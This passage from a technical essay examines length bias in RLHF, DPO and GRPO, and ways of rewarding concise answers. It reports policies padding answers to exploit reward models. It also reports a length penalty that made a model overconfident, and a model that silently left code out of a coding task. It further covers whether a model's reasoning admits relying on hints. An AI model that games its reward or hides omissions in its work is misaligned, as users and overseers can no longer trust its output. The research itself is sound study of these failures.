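QGLAS kept nearly all of the improvement from training, and the other two methods kept between 68% and 76%. To test whether reversals caused the loss, the researchers trained a version of GR3 that ignored every reversed advantage. It kept 87% of the improvement on Qwen3-4B, compared with 76% for the original GR3, so reversals explain part of the loss.

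The comparison is weaker evidence against GR3 than it appears, because it set $\alpha$ to 0.3, about 225 times the value that GR3's developers used for chat, and their models answered without reasoning. QGLAS also didn't prevent a decline on precise instructions, which doesn't show in the averages. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.0 on these before training, 40.1 after training on the reward alone and 39.0 with QGLAS.

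Preserving the sign of every advantage is a good rule only if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Suppose the three answers about tiles form a group with the biased scores used earlier, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. Their average is 1.57, so only the 88-word answer has a positive advantage. QGLAS would give the 31-word answer no bonus, and training would make that answer less likely. An additive penalty of 0.01 points per word would have ranked it first.

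### Length in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no reward to adjust during training, so a correction has to change its loss. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, DPO lengthened the average answer on a Russian-language chat benchmark from 1,388 tokens to 2,064, and the developers switched to GRPO with penalties on length and divergence.

Length enters the DPO loss because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

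$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the total log-probability rises by 0.88 for an answer of 88 tokens and by 0.31 for one of 31. The longer answer's implicit reward therefore rises almost three times as much. When the chosen answer is the longer one, making its tokens slightly more likely is an easy way to reduce the loss.

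Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO is the additive penalty in another form. Suppose the policy should maximise $r - \alpha L$ instead of $r$, with the usual KL penalty. The exact solution then gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha L$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha(L_c - L_r)\right)$$

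The last term attributes part of the rater's choice to length. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the formula gives it a 62% chance of winning before the policy has changed, so training on the pair changes the policy less. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the formula gives it only a 38% chance, and training changes the policy more. Park and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than ordinary DPO's after controlling for length. But $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt, so it has the same weakness as a fixed $\lambda$. The term also didn't stop the win rate from eventually falling in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

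Meng, Xia and Chen took a different approach in *SimPO* (2024). Their implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, and it needs no reference policy:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{L} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The loss also requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{L_c} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{L_r} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

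Without a reference policy, summing log-probabilities would put longer answers at a disadvantage. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.5, the chosen answer has 88 tokens and the rejected one has 31. The sums are −44 and −15.5. If the rejected answer's probability stayed the same, training could match the rater's preference only by raising the chosen answer's average log-probability above −0.18, which means raising a typical token's probability from 61% to 84%. With averages, both answers would start at −0.5.

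Meng and colleagues found that removing the division by length led to long, repetitive answers. With the division, SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 without making answers much longer. But the division corrects only how the reward is calculated, so if raters chose padded answers because they looked thorough, SimPO still learns that preference from the pairs.

Later variants mostly keep the reference policy and change how much each token counts. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* (2024) uses length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. SamPO (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) randomly samples the same number of tokens from both answers and compares only those. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* gives full weight to the longer answer's tokens up to the length of the shorter answer, and less weight to the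 rest.

That last rule assumes that the surplus words come at the end, which isn't true of the answers about tiles. The first 31 words of the 88-word answer run from "Great question!" to "One popular option is bleach." The rule would give the preamble full weight and discount the instructions and the warning about gas.

### Length bias in the GRPO loss

GRPO can favour long answers even if the reward has no length bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced this to a division in the standard loss. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO increases

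$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} A_i \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Dividing by $L_i$ spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a push of −0.01, and each token of a 400-token wrong answer gets only −0.0025. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and the model's mistakes tend to get longer. For correct answers the effect is the opposite, because tokens in short ones get the larger push.

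The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by each answer's length. It also removes the division of advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. With these changes, wrong answers grew less in length, and accuracy did not drop.

Summing over tokens instead of averaging corrects the GRPO loss, although DPO's critics propose the reverse for DPO. The two losses use the sum differently. DPO compares one answer's sum with another's, so a difference in length can affect which answer seems better. In GRPO, the reward has already determined which answer is better, and summing the tokens' contributions gives the true direction of improvement in expected reward, which dividing by each answer's own length would distort.

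A bias in the loss and a bias in the reward need separate corrections. Even with a perfect reward model, GRPO would still divide by each answer's length, and Dr. GRPO would still train a policy to pad its answers if the reward model scored padding highly. The GRPO objective in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* doesn't divide by each answer's length, yet Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length, so the reward model was probably responsible in that case.

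In RLHF, the direction of the loss bias is also harder to predict than in mathematics. Unless all the scores are equal, every group has answers above and below its average. Dividing by length favours shorter answers among those above the average and longer ones among those below it, so the net effect on length depends on how the scores and lengths are distributed.

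## Rewarding concision and elegance directly

If a correction stops length by itself from affecting a reward model's scores, the padded 88-word answer about tiles and the concise 31-word one may score the same, and training would then favour neither. A policy learns to be concise only if the reward penalises unneeded words, so a person or program has to judge which words the reader needs.

### Telling raters what to look for

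A developer can start by instructing raters to choose the shorter of two answers that tell the reader the same things. The developer then trains the reward model on these choices in the usual way, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Most pairs of answers differ in many ways, so padding would decide few of the choices. An editor can make better pairs by deleting whatever the reader doesn't need and keeping the original as the rejected version. Cutting the 88-word answer down to the 31-word one gives such a pair. But the chosen answer is always the shorter one, so a reward model could fit all of these pairs by scoring shorter answers higher.

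The collection therefore also needs pairs in which the shorter answer loses because the editor cut too much, as the 13-word answer does to the 31-word one. If the shorter answer loses in half the pairs, a reward model that uses only length gets half of them wrong.

These pairs reflect an editor's opinion of what readers need. If editors mostly delete greetings and cheerful endings, the reward model may learn to penalise only those, and the policy can then pad its answers in some other way. Raters also have to read closely, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the repetition in assertive answers.

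### A separate score for verbosity

Raters can score several qualities of an answer separately instead of making one overall choice. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of such scores, which NVIDIA collected for 21,362 answers. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3 and 2. Raters judge length against what the question called for, so two answers of equal length can get different verbosity scores.

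However, the scale doesn't separate padding from useful detail. The guidelines allow a 4 for verbosity whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". A wrong answer can still get a 0 for verbosity. Raters also agreed less about verbosity (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79). Checkboxes for irrelevant information, repetition and missing key information come closer to measuring concision, but NVIDIA trains its reward model only on the five scores.

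Because the reward model predicts each score separately, a developer can decide how much each one counts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, NVIDIA's researchers used these weights on the RewardBench benchmark:

$$R = 0.65\,H + 0.8\,C + 0.45\,S + 0.55\,X - 0.4\,V$$

where $H$ is helpfulness, $C$ correctness, $S$ coherence, $X$ complexity and $V$ verbosity. They searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench. That benchmark favours shorter answers, so the negative weight on verbosity may partly reflect it.

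The researchers did not use that weight to train a policy; they kept only the first three terms for PPO and the second round of DPO. Answers stayed about as long as before, averaging 1,514 characters after supervised fine-tuning, 1,497 after PPO and 1,492 after DPO. A reward without a verbosity term therefore doesn't necessarily lengthen answers, though the PPO run lasted only 64 steps.

The data may help explain this. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness in the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's raters less. But the answers in HelpSteer2 were also three times as long on average, and extra detail may have helped less at that length.

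A third method, SteerLM, trains the policy to write answers that match requested scores, so a developer or user can ask for, say, 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. The researchers had requested a verbosity of 4 with the earlier data, but found that 2 worked better with HelpSteer2, which has longer answers. The right verbosity setting depends on which answers the raters saw, and someone still has to choose it for each kind of question.

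### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one prompt. An LLM judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For the question about tiles, the criteria might be that the answer explains how to apply the bleach, recommends opening a window and warns against mixing cleaners.

Such a reward detects omissions well, but it encourages padding, because an extra sentence may meet a criterion and isn't penalized if it doesn't. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with such a reward. Its answers became nearly four times as long. They met more criteria than the starting model's answers, but GPT-5.4, acting as judge, preferred them in only 3.1% of direct comparisons.

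To reward concision directly, the researchers added two general criteria to the rubric, one requiring that every part of an answer be needed and the other that every claim be correct. This barely helped. The average answer was still more than three times as long as before training, and the win rate rose only to 4.3%.

The added criterion probably failed because the whole answer either passes or fails it. If 20 sentences are unnecessary, deleting one doesn't increase the reward while the other 19 remain. Passing the criterion may also add no more reward than covering one extra point, which is usually easier.

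The researchers' own reward, FORK, judges each sentence separately. An LLM judge decides which criteria each sentence helps to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so sentence $i$ receives

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

where $m_{ji}$ is 1 if the sentence helps with criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ is the number of sentences that help with it. Criteria that no sentence addresses give no credit. The judge also sets a threshold, and a sentence whose credit reaches it counts as necessary.

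Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Coverage, $C$, is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The reward combines them:

$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the importance of coverage and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, precision and coverage count equally. The reward is low if either one is low. When the researchers used a simple average instead, coverage fell by 6.3 percentage points, because high precision could make up for missing content.

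Take the 88-word answer and the three criteria above. FORK first discards greetings and transitions, which removes "Great question!" and probably the sentence that begins "Fortunately". Five sentences remain:

| Sentence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Mould is common in damp bathrooms | 0 |
| Bleach is one popular option | 0.5 |
| How to apply the bleach | 0.5 |
| Open a window, and never mix cleaners | 2 |
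| You can enjoy a clean bathroom | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, three of the five sentences are necessary, so precision is 0.6. Coverage is 1 and the reward is 0.75. The 31-word answer gets a reward of 1 because each of its three sentences meets a criterion.

The example also shows two flaws in the method. FORK removes "Great question!" before scoring, so the phrase isn't penalized. The sentence that explains how to use bleach loses half its credit to the one that merely introduces bleach, so a threshold of 0.6 would mark the instructions as unnecessary.

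Even so, FORK did much better than the general criterion. The table shows results on the medical questions, with win rates against the starting policy.

| Reward | Criteria met | Precision | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
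| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In the fifth row, the judge labels each sentence necessary or unnecessary without dividing credit. That version seems much worse than full FORK, but with a different judging prompt the two had almost the same win rate, 84.6% and 84.8%. The evidence for judging sentences one at a time is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the credit system.

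A bigger worry is that the rubric now defines what the reader needs. Suppose its author forgets the criterion about mixing cleaners. A coverage reward gives the 31-word answer full marks with or without its warning. Under FORK, the warning counts as an unnecessary sentence, so the answer scores 0.8 with it and 1 without it. The penalty therefore rewards the model for leaving out a warning that the rubric missed.

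Ryu and colleagues report some evidence on how often this matters. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own criteria, FORK's policy met 25.2% of them and the coverage-only policy 25.9%, so the shorter answers lost little. GPT-5.4 also rated the FORK answers for safety on a seven-point scale, and scored them 1.67 points higher than those from coverage-based training. The gap in criteria met was larger on a separate research benchmark of science questions, where FORK's policy met 58.9% and the coverage-only policy 64.4%.

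The criteria can also conflict. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) includes a rubric that calls for "each sentence carrying new information", coverage of all major aspects of the prompt (including edge cases), and a succinct takeaway at the end when there are trade-offs to discuss. A closing takeaway usually repeats something, so the judge has to decide which instruction counts more.

Rules against filler can also remove expressions of uncertainty. A ban on opening compliments such as "Great question!" would lose nothing, but a ban on disclaimers would remove "I might be wrong", which is useful information unless the model has good reason to be sure. If the rubric also asks for one clear recommendation, an answer that presents a disputed question as settled can score higher than one that describes the disagreement.

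### Length limits from the user

When a user asks for at most 50 words, the model doesn't have to guess how long the answer can be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that many requests have no single right length, because it depends on things like whether the user is reading on a phone or listening to a voice. The researchers added word limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts, setting each limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time.

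Their training method makes new preference pairs from old ones. Suppose a rater preferred the 88-word answer about tiles to the 31-word one. The method adds a limit of 98 words to the prompt, which both answers meet, and keeps the rater's choice. It then makes a second copy with a limit between the two lengths, say 50 words, and reverses the choice because the longer answer is now too long. If the rater had preferred the shorter answer, it would win under both limits. The policy trains on the original and new pairs with ordinary DPO.

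With Llama 2 70B, this method cut length-limit violations from 65.8% under ordinary DPO to 7.1%. DPO with a length penalty reduced them only to 45.0%, since rewarding shorter answers in general doesn't teach a model to meet a particular limit. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, but nearly all of that gain came from obeying the limit, because any answer over it lost automatically. Among answers within the limit, ordinary DPO won about 13.5% of comparisons and the new method 14.6%.

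The method didn't reliably shorten answers when the prompt set no length limit. The average answer from Llama 2 70B grew from 211 words under ordinary DPO to 220, while the average from Llama 3 8B fell from 188 to 158.

The reversed choice also doesn't teach the policy what to cut. If the original pair is the 31-word answer and the 13-word one, a limit of 20 words makes the 13-word answer the winner, even though it omits the warning. An answer can include the warning in 15 words: "Scrub with diluted bleach, then rinse. Ventilate. Never mix bleach with other cleaners: poisonous gas." Ranking a third answer like this above the 13-word one would teach the policy to drop less important words first.

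The training used only maximum word limits, always phrased the same way. *LIFEBench* (2025) tests a wider range, with three kinds of length instruction and ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese).

Developers can also state a general rule. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that Anthropic used Claude 3's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to ask for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. The researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts. A developer could give the same rule to raters or an LLM judge, but they would have to decide what counts as simple, and even the answer to a simple question about cleaning tiles still needs the warning about gas.

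### Learning from concise examples

A model can also learn concision by imitation, before any preference training. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI compared models that answer questions about images, some trained on a public dataset and others on a version the company had curated for concise, correct answers. The training didn't reward brevity, so the model had no score to exploit.

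Curation improved accuracy as well as length. In a regression that controlled for answer length, models trained on curated data were correct 17.6 percentage points more often than those trained on the original data. Most of that gain probably comes from better examples in general, since the comparison removes the effect of length.

At equal length, the curated models scored 4 to 7 points lower than the wordier Qwen models, which often write out their reasoning. DatologyAI sorted the tests into eight groups of abilities. Written reasoning beat curation in four groups among models with two billion parameters, but in only one among models with four billion. The concise and reasoning models also got different questions right, so the short answers weren't simply compressed versions of the long ones. A developer who trained only on short answers could therefore lose some abilities.

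DatologyAI summarises the savings as computation per correct answer, estimated as

$$\frac{2 N n}{\text{accuracy}}$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $n$ the average number of tokens. Its own four-billion-parameter model needed about a thirty-fifth as much as Qwen3.5-4B. This is a useful measure of cost but would make a poor reward. Halving the length of answers halves the numerator, so accuracy could fall from 70% to 36% and the cost per correct answer would still improve. DatologyAI reports accuracy alongside it for this reason.

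Curation also relies on a proxy, the rule that decides which examples to keep. DatologyAI could test its rule on questions whose answers a program or judge can mark as correct. For advice, a rule that keeps short, accurate examples would accept the 13-word answer about tiles, and a model trained on many such examples would learn to leave out warnings. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the model would be imitating its examples faithfully.

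### Elegance in prose

Elegance is harder to collect feedback on, because inexperienced raters may not recognise it and LLM judges may rate their own style higher. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which a language model chose its own passage over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and listed "Conciseness and Clarity" as its first reason. An LLM judge given a rubric with those words might make the same choice.

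The researchers instead learned from 1,282 paragraphs of 150 to 400 words that a language model had written and an expert had then revised. Each version had a quality score from 1 to 10. An edit carries more information than a choice between two answers, because a rater who dislikes both answers still has to pick one, while an editor can write something better.

The researchers used these edits to train reward models to pick the better of two paragraphs, to score a single paragraph, or to do both. Their best model agreed with people on 74% of 4,729 judgements of writing quality. General language models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

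They also used the scores to improve text. A separate model found weak passages in a draft, suggested edits and produced several revisions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

That is a real improvement over asking a general model, but experts still disagreed with the reward model about a third of the time. The researchers used it only to choose among a limited number of revisions. Training a policy to maximize its score would favor outputs it wrongly rates highly much more strongly, as Gao and colleagues found with other reward models.

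The scores also depend on a particular group's taste. In every training pair the expert's version is better, so a reward model could learn to recognise traces of AI writing, such as stock phrases, instead of what makes prose good. The benchmark partly guards against this by including 300 pairs in which people wrote both passages. The benchmark doesn't test whether advice is true or complete, and a reward for good prose alone could favour a well-written answer that doesn't help.

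### Elegance in proofs

Mathematics offers a case in which shortening is much safer. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A developer can ask a policy to shorten such a proof and reward it only if the result still passes:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - L/L_0 & \text{if the new proof passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

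where $L_0$ is the length of the original and $L$ the length of the new version, and a longer version also gets zero. A policy that deletes a necessary step earns nothing. It must also leave the theorem unchanged and add no assumptions, which a program can check too. Nobody needs to guess what the reader requires, because the reader is a program with fixed rules.

The reward uses length as a proxy for elegance, but a short proof may not be elegant. To prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, a policy can write one command that makes the proof assistant do the addition. That proof is valid and very short, but unlike the longer proof by pairing, it doesn't show why the total is 5,050. Verified shortening can remove redundant steps without risking correctness, but someone who wants an explanation still has to judge the explanation.

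### Four answers under each signal

The answers about tiles show how these signals can conflict. A fourth answer might read smoothly but contain almost no advice: "A clean bathroom begins with patience. Treat the mould gently but firmly, choose a product you trust, and let time and care do the rest."

The scores below are illustrative and based on assumed ratings, not experimental results. Each signal has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

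| Signal | Terse, no warning (13 words) | Concise (31 words) | Padded (88 words) | Polished but empty (25 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater's ranking | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 4th |
| Attribute scores without verbosity | 6.15 | 7.60 | 7.60 | 3.25 |
| Attribute scores with verbosity | 6.15 | 7.20 | 6.00 | 2.85 |
| Rubric coverage | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage and precision | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
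| Limit of 40 words | Meets it | Meets it | Exceeds it | Meets it |
| Filter for short, accurate examples | Keeps it | Keeps it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Prose score out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The attribute rows use NVIDIA's weights but leave out complexity, which is assumed equal for all four answers. The concise and padded answers both get 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The terse answer gets 3, 3 and 4, and the empty one gets 1, 1 and 4. For verbosity, the terse answer gets 0, the concise and empty ones get 1, and the padded one gets 4.

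Subtracting verbosity correctly ranks the concise answer above the padded one, where before they tied. But it also ranks the terse answer above the padded one, even though the terse answer lacks the safety warning that the padded one includes. If the rater doesn't notice the missing warning and gives the terse answer 4 for everything but verbosity, it scores 7.60 and beats the concise answer too. Without the verbosity term, the same oversight would only have produced a tie.

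The prose score ranks the empty answer first, so it shouldn't be the whole reward. A developer could apply it only to answers that meet every criterion in the rubric. The concise and padded answers both do, and the concise one scores higher.

This arrangement rewards both content and style, but it works only if the rubric's author thought of the danger. If the only criterion were to explain how to apply the bleach, the terse answer would score 1 for coverage and precision, and the concise answer would score 0.5 because its two safety sentences would count as unnecessary.

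## What else changes when answers are made shorter

A model trained with a length penalty can shorten its answers by cutting expressions of doubt or steps of reasoning as well as padding. Researchers have to measure more than length to find out what it cut.

### Overconfidence after a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on general requests. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained the model for 600 steps with each of four random seeds at each setting.

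The policies then answered factual questions from two tests. MMLU is multiple-choice and covers many academic subjects. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions without answer options, and for these the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the TriviaQA answers were correct.

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and computed

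$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_k - \text{accuracy}_k\big|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in band $k$ and $n$ is the total. If a model says it is 90% sure of some answers and gets 60% of them right, that band has a gap of 0.3.

The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
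| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
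| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Training without a penalty caused no such drop, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy (last row), measured as how often the model gives up a correct answer when asked whether it is sure, did not change significantly.

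The model's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase, and slightly higher confidence accounts for the other 0.04. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident as it got more questions wrong.

The model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it had been more confident in the correct one about 72% of the time, and this fell to 65%. A developer can scale down confidence that is uniformly too high, but that doesn't change which answers the model is surest of.

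The size of the harm is very uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in one run's accuracy is only about three percentage points either way. The interval for the stronger penalty is much wider, from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs must have differed widely. Some may have lost little accuracy while others lost far more than 15 points. With the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance, which the researchers attribute to having only four runs.

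Training without a penalty also added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little length to correct. This was perhaps partly because the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens during training. The weaker penalty brought the average back to about where it started. The clear damage appeared with the stronger penalty, which pushed the average well below that. A developer who only wanted to undo the growth from training might therefore have avoided most of the harm.

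The stronger penalty was large compared with typical differences in score. An answer 100 tokens longer than another had to score eight points higher to offset the penalty. That is close to the average gap between good and bad answers for the related Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is 10.7 points.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and used a single LLM judge for all the TriviaQA results. They also did not check whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy. They consider this unlikely because rescaling the confidence figures could not produce the fall in accuracy, which is true but doesn't rule out refusals.

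### How a penalty could remove doubt

The researchers suggest that this happens because the penalty discourages hedging. Models can write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and elaboration, so cutting these saves tokens. Reward models also tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

Fein and colleagues measured this second effect in five reward models, including the one in the GRPO experiment. They took questions from four benchmarks and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". A reward model that knows the subject should rank the answers in this order:

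$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which is the reverse of the correct order. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Under a length penalty, a hedge therefore lowers the policy's reward in two ways. The hedge in this test adds about nine tokens, for which the stronger penalty would subtract about 0.7 points, and the reward model would lower the reward further. When its answer is a guess, the policy can raise its reward by deleting the hedge and keeping the guess.

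Deleting hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" could explain why a policy sounds surer, but not why it gets more questions wrong, because the guess itself stays the same. The policies may also have cut text that had helped them reach an answer, but the researchers did not test this.

The link between hedging and stated confidence is also indirect. "84%" is no longer than "60%", so the penalty gives a policy no direct reason to state a higher number. For lost hedges to explain higher stated confidence, dropping them in ordinary answers would have to change how the model reports probabilities on trivia questions. The researchers did not count hedges. They also did not test whether the reward model favoured higher stated confidence in the policies' own answers, which they suggest checking by comparing answers to the same prompt while controlling for length.

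A second training run could test the explanation more directly. Fein and colleagues used the projection method described earlier to remove a direction for hedging from the reward models' activations. Each reward model then scored direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. If a policy trained on one of these edited reward models still became overconfident under a length penalty, the reward model's bias against hedging would not be the main cause.

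### Shorter reasoning in mathematics

A length penalty did less harm in a 2026 experiment on mathematical reasoning. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, on 2,400 problems with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations longer an attempt is than the average correct attempt at the same problem. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct attempt of average length gets 0.8, and even a very long one gets more than 0.6.

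Accuracy held up on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. However, each version of the model attempted each problem only once, so the researchers could have missed a modest decline.

The researchers also tested whether the model's written reasoning disclosed what had influenced its answers. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Models trained with a penalty acknowledged this more often, and the rate rose roughly in line with how much their reasoning had shortened. The same pattern appeared in two other small models.

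Short reasoning may already have been more candid before training, and the penalty may simply have produced more of it. This would explain only about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. The result also depends on how acknowledgement is defined. Earlier work that searched for words such as "professor" found a decrease, but such a search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore the advice.

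The penalty encouraged shortcuts. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one spelling mistake and asked it to count the mistakes. Before training with the penalty, the model checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. Afterwards it was right in 84. In half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

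A similar change appeared in a coding task. The model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After training with the penalty, it often made the change correctly but left out unchanged functions that came later. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing, the model completed the task as well as before. It seems to have mainly skipped copying unchanged code, but anyone who pasted in its answer would have lost working code. The model's reasoning contained no mention of the omission.

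Several differences could explain why this experiment found shortcuts and Lamparth and colleagues found overconfidence. A program that checks mathematics gives hesitant and confident correct answers the same reward, but a reward model may not. The mathematics penalty also applied only to correct attempts, whereas in the GRPO experiment on general requests, a bad answer gained four points relative to a good one if it was 50 tokens shorter.

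The models also had different amounts of text to cut. Mathematical reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and often includes repeated checks, and the researchers eventually reduced Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. A 200-token answer contains less unnecessary text, and the user would have read any doubts that were cut from it.

The results may not conflict, because admitting to using a hint is different from knowing how likely an answer is to be right. The mathematics researchers did not ask their models for probabilities, but they compared answers to 100 ordinary chat requests, and an LLM judge found about as many confident falsehoods with the penalty as without it. That is some evidence against a large rise in overconfidence, but a small rise could easily go unnoticed in 100 requests.

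### Reasoning about long documents

Shortening reasoning did more damage when a task required many details from a long document. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, for CL-bench. This benchmark has 1,899 tasks and counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with the share of criteria met as the reward. One version penalised reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, and the penalty grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000. Another version gave half the weight to meeting all the criteria.

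| Training | CL-bench score | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.8 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Rubric reward | 24.6 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Rubric reward with length penalty | 20.9 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Half the weight on meeting every criterion | 22.8 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The rubric reward made answers 72% longer, much as rubrics did in the medical experiment described earlier. The model also broke rules against fabrication slightly more often, apparently because it wrote more to meet more criteria.

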